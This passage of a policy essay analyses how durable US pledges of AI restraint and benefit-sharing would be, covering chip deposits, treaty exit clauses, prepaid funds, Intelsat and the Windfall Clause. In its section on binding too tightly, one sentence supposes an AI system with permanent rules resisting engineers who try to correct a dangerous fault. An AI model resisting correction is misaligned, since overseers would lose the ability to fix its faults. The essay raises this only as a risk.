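The United States could put valuable property in another country's possession and forfeit it if the United States broke its pledge. Money would be a poor choice, because a patient government could wait for repayment and then attack. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips. An American company could use chips in a neutral country, for example, over the internet for as long as the United States kept its pledge. If the United States broke it, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

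A new president could not revoke this deposit with a signature, which makes it unusually well suited to surviving turnover. The president could try to capture the chips, but the host might destroy them as soon as an attack on someone else began. A slower method would be to build more chips at home until the ones abroad no longer mattered. AI chips age quickly, so the deposit would need regular additions, and a successor could simply stop making them. (Patell and Guest raise the possibility of depositing historical artefacts instead, since AI would not make those any more plentiful.)

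The deposit would also have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from dominance. Washington has been tightening its controls on advanced chips abroad, so a plan to put a large share of them out of its reach would face strong opposition. Patell and Guest themselves think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such a loss of sovereignty today.

An automatic penalty would shut down something valuable when sensors detected an American first strike, for example by cutting power to military data centres. The paper mentions snapback, the procedure that restored UN sanctions on Iran, as a partial precedent. But snapback worked against Iran partly because other governments controlled the sanctions. A switch inside an American base would be controlled by the president it was supposed to punish. A later president could have engineers disconnect it or build new data centres without one.

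Both devices are more credible when another country controls the penalty, and less likely to win approval in Washington for the same reason.

### How a country would leave an AI agreement

Few proposals for AI agreements explain how they would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, tries to fill this gap for a cap on training that binds China and the members of NATO. The terms would be:

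1. The agreement lasts five years. During that time a new organisation proposes conditions under which the parties could safely relax the cap.
2. The conditions must deal with AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
3. If the parties cannot agree on conditions by the end, they may extend the agreement for two years or terminate it.
4. A party may withdraw because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

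None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveys sets out how to judge when it has achieved its purpose and can end. Most focus on what happens if one country wants to leave. Finke proposes specifying the conditions for ending later, an idea that comes from the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. That convention began with research because governments were not yet sure what to do, but in Finke's version the restrictions would apply from the start.

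The four-month notice period would let a hostile successor who gave notice on inauguration day, 20 January, leave by 20 May. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. This is a sensible reason for a short notice period in an emergency, but not for letting a new president leave as quickly after an election. Under a clause like the ABM Treaty's, the president alone would decide which events were extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal.

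Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so four months' warning would not give China time to close the gap. The naval treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, so when Japan announced in December 1934 that it was leaving, the other navies had until the end of 1936 to prepare. A longer notice period for AI would give partners similar protection, but it could leave members bound while an outsider overtook them. A compromise would allow a four-month exit only if an outsider was approaching the cap, and require a year or more otherwise.

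The five-year term has a similar problem because it would always include at least one American presidential election, and two if the parties signed in the year before an election. A president who disliked the agreement would only have to reject the proposed conditions and any extension, without withdrawing. However, Finke thinks governments are more likely to break a commitment that offers no way out, and in this case little except their reputation would make them keep it.

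### The risk of binding too tightly

Researchers disagree widely about what an AI agreement should limit, which is a good reason not to make its details permanent. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals whose thresholds for regulating a model ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations, a ten-thousand-fold difference. One proposal would have governments review the threshold every year, while other researchers recommend every couple of months. A treaty that fixed the wrong threshold for a decade could ban harmless systems or permit dangerous ones.

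Permanent rules inside AI systems would be more worrying. A system that resisted every attempt to remove its respect for sovereignty might also resist engineers trying to correct a dangerous fault. A government could also use the same technique to make its own bad principles permanent.

A rival could also exploit an American commitment. If sensors triggered an automatic penalty that shut down the US military's computers, an enemy might fake evidence of an American attack to trigger it, then attack. Rivals might also use the new commitment mechanisms to demand promises that go well beyond respect for their survival. Most of the measures in *Demonstrating Restraint* would bind only the United States, and the paper leaves the design of joint commitments among several countries to future research.

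Some Americans would object to reassuring an adversary at all. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would benefit too, by avoiding a war that would do it enormous damage even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the best chance of winning. Their answer seems right for modest measures, but an untested switch that could disable American defences might make war more likely.

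### How long the promise has to last

Many of these difficulties shrink if the promise does not have to last forever. Patell and Guest argue that rivals might expect to catch up in AI or gain some other advantage, so they would need protection only until the balance of power changed. The deposit of chips, for example, could end a set number of years after the United States reached an agreed level of AI.

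Rivals may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it first, or that the United States would use it against them. If a rival put these chances at 30%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the ones before, it would see a 6% chance overall of the United States using such an advantage against it. A modest measure that cut the last figure to 20% would halve the total to 3%, which might be enough to dissuade the rival from attacking even though some risk remained.

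A short period of danger would also include fewer elections. If an American lead lasted seven months and began at a random time, the chance of a presidential inauguration during the lead would be only about 15%. But rivals have to decide before the lead begins whether to trust the promise. If they expect the lead to begin in 2031, a promise made in 2027 must first survive the 2028 election.

A lead might also persist, since, as Patell and Guest note, a small initial advantage in AI could compound into a much larger one. Rivals that expected this would need a promise of restraint with no end date, and they would have the most reason to attack before the lead began.

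## Whether a US pledge to share AI's benefits could last

An AI benefit-sharing pledge is a promise to give other states access to AI or part of the wealth it creates. A president might offer one to reward countries that accept limits on their own AI development, or to help poorer countries. Recipients would come to rely on it. For example, a health ministry that has built its clinics' software around a subsidised American model cannot easily replace it if a new president ends the subsidy.

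### What Washington could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups the options by stage of production: the resources that go into AI, the finished systems, and the money they earn. A recipient worried about the next American election also needs to know what it would keep if the sharing stopped.

| What the US shares | Examples | What the recipient keeps afterwards |
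| --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Subsidised use over the internet; downloadable models | Only the models it has downloaded |
| Computing power | Cloud credits; chips | The chips, until they are out of date |
| Technical help | Training for engineers; datasets | Skills and data, if the engineers stay |
| Money | Grants; shares in AI companies | Whatever has already arrived |

Cloud computing leaves the recipient vulnerable because providers can adjust or withdraw access as needs change, though Dennis and colleagues count this as an advantage. A downloadable model is much safer for the recipient because nobody can recall it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts the Chamberlen family, who kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations, with Volvo, which let every carmaker use its 1959 seat belt without paying royalties.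 Releasing a model would be about as hard to undo as Volvo's decision, which would also make release dangerous if the model could help someone build a weapon.

The donor's motive affects how long the sharing is likely to last. Some donors want to reduce poverty or help countries develop their own AI. Dennis and colleagues also list more self-interested motives, such as persuading other countries to adopt safety standards, discouraging them from racing to build AI, and winning allies and customers. Generosity has a poor record, with only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeding the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Both American parties support competing with China, so that is probably a more durable motive than generosity.

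### What Washington offers now

The United States now mostly offers other countries permission to buy its AI. The American AI Exports Program, which the administration has renamed the American SI Exports Program (for "super intelligence"), invites groups of companies to propose packages that include chips, models and applications. The government then promotes the approved packages abroad. It approved the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026, according to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

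Approved groups may get faster export licence reviews and priority access to federal credit, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* says each proposal must name its foreign competitors and show how it would advance American interests. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

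Washington also makes agreements with individual governments. On 23 November it agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company can receive up to 100,000 of them. The other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies run, so Washington would keep considerable influence over those chips.

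Agreements with allies are looser. The State Department started a programme in August 2026 to speed up trade in AI-related goods with them, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). In September 2025, Britain and the United States signed a nonbinding technology agreement that covered AI, but Washington suspended it three months later in a trade dispute.

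*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes deliberate sharing from the spread of AI through markets. A reasonable test is whether the recipient gets something it could not have bought at the market price. Cheap federal credit might pass this test. The Qatar deal does not, because the announcement mentions no discount and the US government promises only to allow the sale.

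The Qatar deal is still a commitment, but a modest one. Its figure of "up to" 300,000 chips sets no minimum, and it covers a period that ends about three weeks before the next president takes office. Access can also change quickly. Four months after easing chip controls for the United Arab Emirates, Washington added a new licence requirement there, with an exception for certain preapproved buyers and sellers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

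### Ending a pledge by doing nothing

A US pledge to share AI's benefits would lapse if officials did nothing, whereas a president would have to act to break a pledge of restraint, for example by training a forbidden model. Officials would have to approve funding each year, issue each licence and provide each new model, and a later president who opposed the pledge could simply stop. Deadlock in Congress, which protects statutes from repeal, would block a yearly appropriation. Even money that Congress approves may not reach its recipients, as the closure of USAID and the cuts to PEPFAR showed.

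A pledge to share benefits is easier to sustain than a pledge of restraint in two respects. Recipients notice a missed payment at once, while rivals may never notice a broken promise of restraint. A later government can also resume payments, but a single forbidden training run could do permanent harm. Even if payments resumed, a country that had shut down its own AI project in return for access would still have lost several years. Dennis and colleagues warn that recipients who plan around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the donor withdraws them.

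### What a 20-year pledge is worth

Suppose the United States promises $10 billion a year for 20 years, starting with a new presidential term. The pledge has a 60% chance of surviving each of the next four elections, like the contested promise in the earlier survival example, and nobody revives it once it ends.

| Presidential term | Chance that payments continue | Expected payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
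| First | 100% | $40 billion |
| Second | 60% | $24 billion |
| Third | 36% | $14.4 billion |
| Fourth | 21.6% | $8.6 billion |
| Fifth | 13% | $5.2 billion |
| Total | | about $92 billion of $200 billion |

Outcomes vary widely around the average, with a 40% chance that recipients get only $40 billion and a 13% chance that they get the full amount.

The United States could avoid this risk by paying into a fund at the start. If money earns 4% a year, a single payment of about $72 billion would be worth as much to the recipients, on average, as the $200 billion pledge. About $136 billion would pay them $10 billion every year for 20 years. Presidents may still prefer the pledge, because $200 billion is a more impressive figure to announce and later governments would have to pay most of it.

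As a compromise, each government could pay for the next term before leaving office. Expected payments would rise to about $127 billion, and recipients would have four years' warning before the money ran out. But the first government would have to pay for two terms, which might make it less willing to start.

### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways of organising a pledge. It assumes that a new US government wants to stop the sharing.

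| Test | Yearly appropriations | Prepaid fund | Jointly owned organisation | Company obligation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the asset | Congress and the president | The fund's trustees | The members, under their voting rules | The company, under US law |
| Export controls | Can block chips bought with the money | Cannot take back the money, but can block American chips | Can block new chips | Can block chips and perhaps models, but not ordinary payments |
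| Remote cut-off | Easy if the aid is an American cloud service | Trustees can look for another supplier | Difficult if members run the machines themselves | Easy, since the company runs the service |
| Nationalisation | Changes little | Threatens assets in the country that seizes them | Threatens facilities in the country that seizes them | Gives the US government the profits |
| Bankruptcy | Recipients need a new supplier | The fund loses any shares it owns in the failed company | Members pay more or lose the service | Leaves little or nothing to share |

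Export controls are a problem for every design that needs American chips, and they can apply even to chips already installed abroad. Models are less restricted for now, because the November 2026 rule removed Biden's control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. A later administration could restore that control by regulation.

The prepaid fund does best in this comparison, provided the United States cannot freeze the fund's assets. If the trustees kept the money in American banks, a president might be able to use emergency powers to block it. Biden's $20 billion loan for Ukraine shows that prepayment can work, at least for a sum that size.

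*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes a public-private partnership to spread access to advanced AI and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank. The bank stores low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails. The United States contributed about a third of the original $150 million, but the agency owns the uranium, so a new president cannot cancel the gift. A bank of AI chips would be harder to maintain because chips go out of date within a few years, while uranium keeps for decades.

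A prepaid fund also cannot distribute wealth that AI has not yet created. Dennis and colleagues describe a partial solution, in which a public body buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally. The recipients would gain without another vote in Congress if AI made those companies enormously rich, but they would lose much of what they had been given if the companies failed.

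### Intelsat

Intelsat, an organisation that ran communications satellites, is the best precedent for joint ownership. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964, when only the United States and the Soviet Union could launch satellites. Members invested in the system and shared its revenue. A private company, COMSAT, held the US share and had a monopoly on connecting US carriers to the system. By 2000 Intelsat had 144 member countries, according to *Open Access to Monopoly Cable Platforms Versus Direct Access To Competitive International Telecommunications Satellite Facilities*.

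The founders tied votes to investment. COMSAT began with about 61% of the votes, but major decisions also needed support from members holding another 12.5%. Under permanent rules that took effect in 1973, each member's share depended on how much it used the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. Important decisions needed either two thirds of the weighted votes or the agreement of all but three board members. By the late 1990s, the American share had fallen to about a fifth.

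American policy changed anyway. In 1984 Ronald Reagan decided that private competitors to Intelsat were in the national interest. In 2000 a Republican Congress passed, and Bill Clinton signed, a law that would restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company. Intelsat became one in July 2001.

Intelsat's limits on American votes did not protect its other members, because the United States used its own market to put pressure on them. A jointly owned AI organisation would be exposed to similar pressure through its chip supply. But Intelsat's members did much better than most partners do when the United States reverses a commitment. They had used the service for decades, the satellites kept working, and their national telecom operators received shares in the new company. Those shares protected their investment but not their control, and the protection did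 not last, since the private company filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

### An allied partnership led by Washington

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies train the most advanced AI models together. The partnership would start with a pilot, expand if that went well and eventually absorb separate projects. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a leading training run could require hundreds of billions of dollars and five gigawatts of power, so allies would have good reason to pool their money. The allies would also get access to advanced chips.

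The partnership would be US-led, as Belfield's name for it indicates. Leaving the main decisions with Washington would make American approval easier to get, but would also make the partnership more vulnerable to electoral turnover. If the machines and models were in the United States, a new president could exclude a partner that had already given up its own project. Allies could reduce this risk by keeping a working copy of each model and enough chips to run it.

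A president might refuse to hand over copies of the most powerful models, partly because each copy would be another target for thieves. Judging by Intelsat's experience, a more acceptable compromise may be for the United States to start with a majority of the votes and have its share fall on a fixed schedule. Intelsat's members accepted American control in 1964 partly because the agreement was temporary and they expected to negotiate a new one.

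### Company obligations

Companies could also promise to share their profits directly. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal described by Dennis and colleagues, an AI company commits to giving away part of its profits above a very high threshold. The company commits while such profits are still unlikely, so the promise costs it little at first. If the threshold were 1% of world output, the company would owe nothing until its yearly profits passed about $1.1 trillion, several times what any company has earned in a year.

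A Windfall Clause is less exposed to elections than foreign aid because Congress does not have to approve the payments. But a company can abandon its commitments too. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, then dropped the cap in October 2025 when it restructured to attract investment. A legally binding contract would be harder to escape, especially if an outside trust could sue to enforce it.

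The clause could fail just when it mattered most. If one company earned more than 1% of world output, Congress would surely want to tax or control it. Lawmakers could tax away most of the windfall before the company calculated what it owed abroad, or the government could take over the company and refuse to pay. Americans who wanted the money could vote for politicians who supported these measures, and the foreign beneficiaries would have no vote to oppose them.

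### Whether donors would give up control

The most durable designs require the United States to give up control, which it may refuse to do. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most strategically important, which is also when recipients would need it most. A donor also has a legitimate reason to keep some control, because if it shares AI in return for safety measures, it must be able to stop when a recipient abandons them.

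An independent board could suspend a recipient for breaches listed in the agreement. The United States would keep some leverage over recipients, but a new president could not stop the sharing just because he or she disliked it. Washington might accept such a board for medical AI or cash grants, but it is much less likely to accept one for models that could help another country develop weapons.

A pledge may not be necessary, because the United States often shares things when doing so suits its own interests. It gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent collisions. Reagan offered civilians around the world free use of GPS in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, and every president since has continued the service. The military needs the satellites anyway, and it costs nothing to serve an extra user.

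AI is different because each additional user takes up computing power that someone else could use. The rules on chip sales to China already put American customers first. Markets also serve people who can pay. In January 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries, according to Dennis and colleagues, and about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection. Prices may keep falling, and free models already reach many people online, but neither helps people without electricity.

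Commercial and security interests will probably sustain sales to countries like Qatar better than a pledge would. The exports programme favours proposals for markets where American companies compete with Chinese ones, so a country that can buy from either has some protection if Washington changes its terms. A poor country that neither power is competing for has little to bargain with, and would gain most from a fund that had already received the money.
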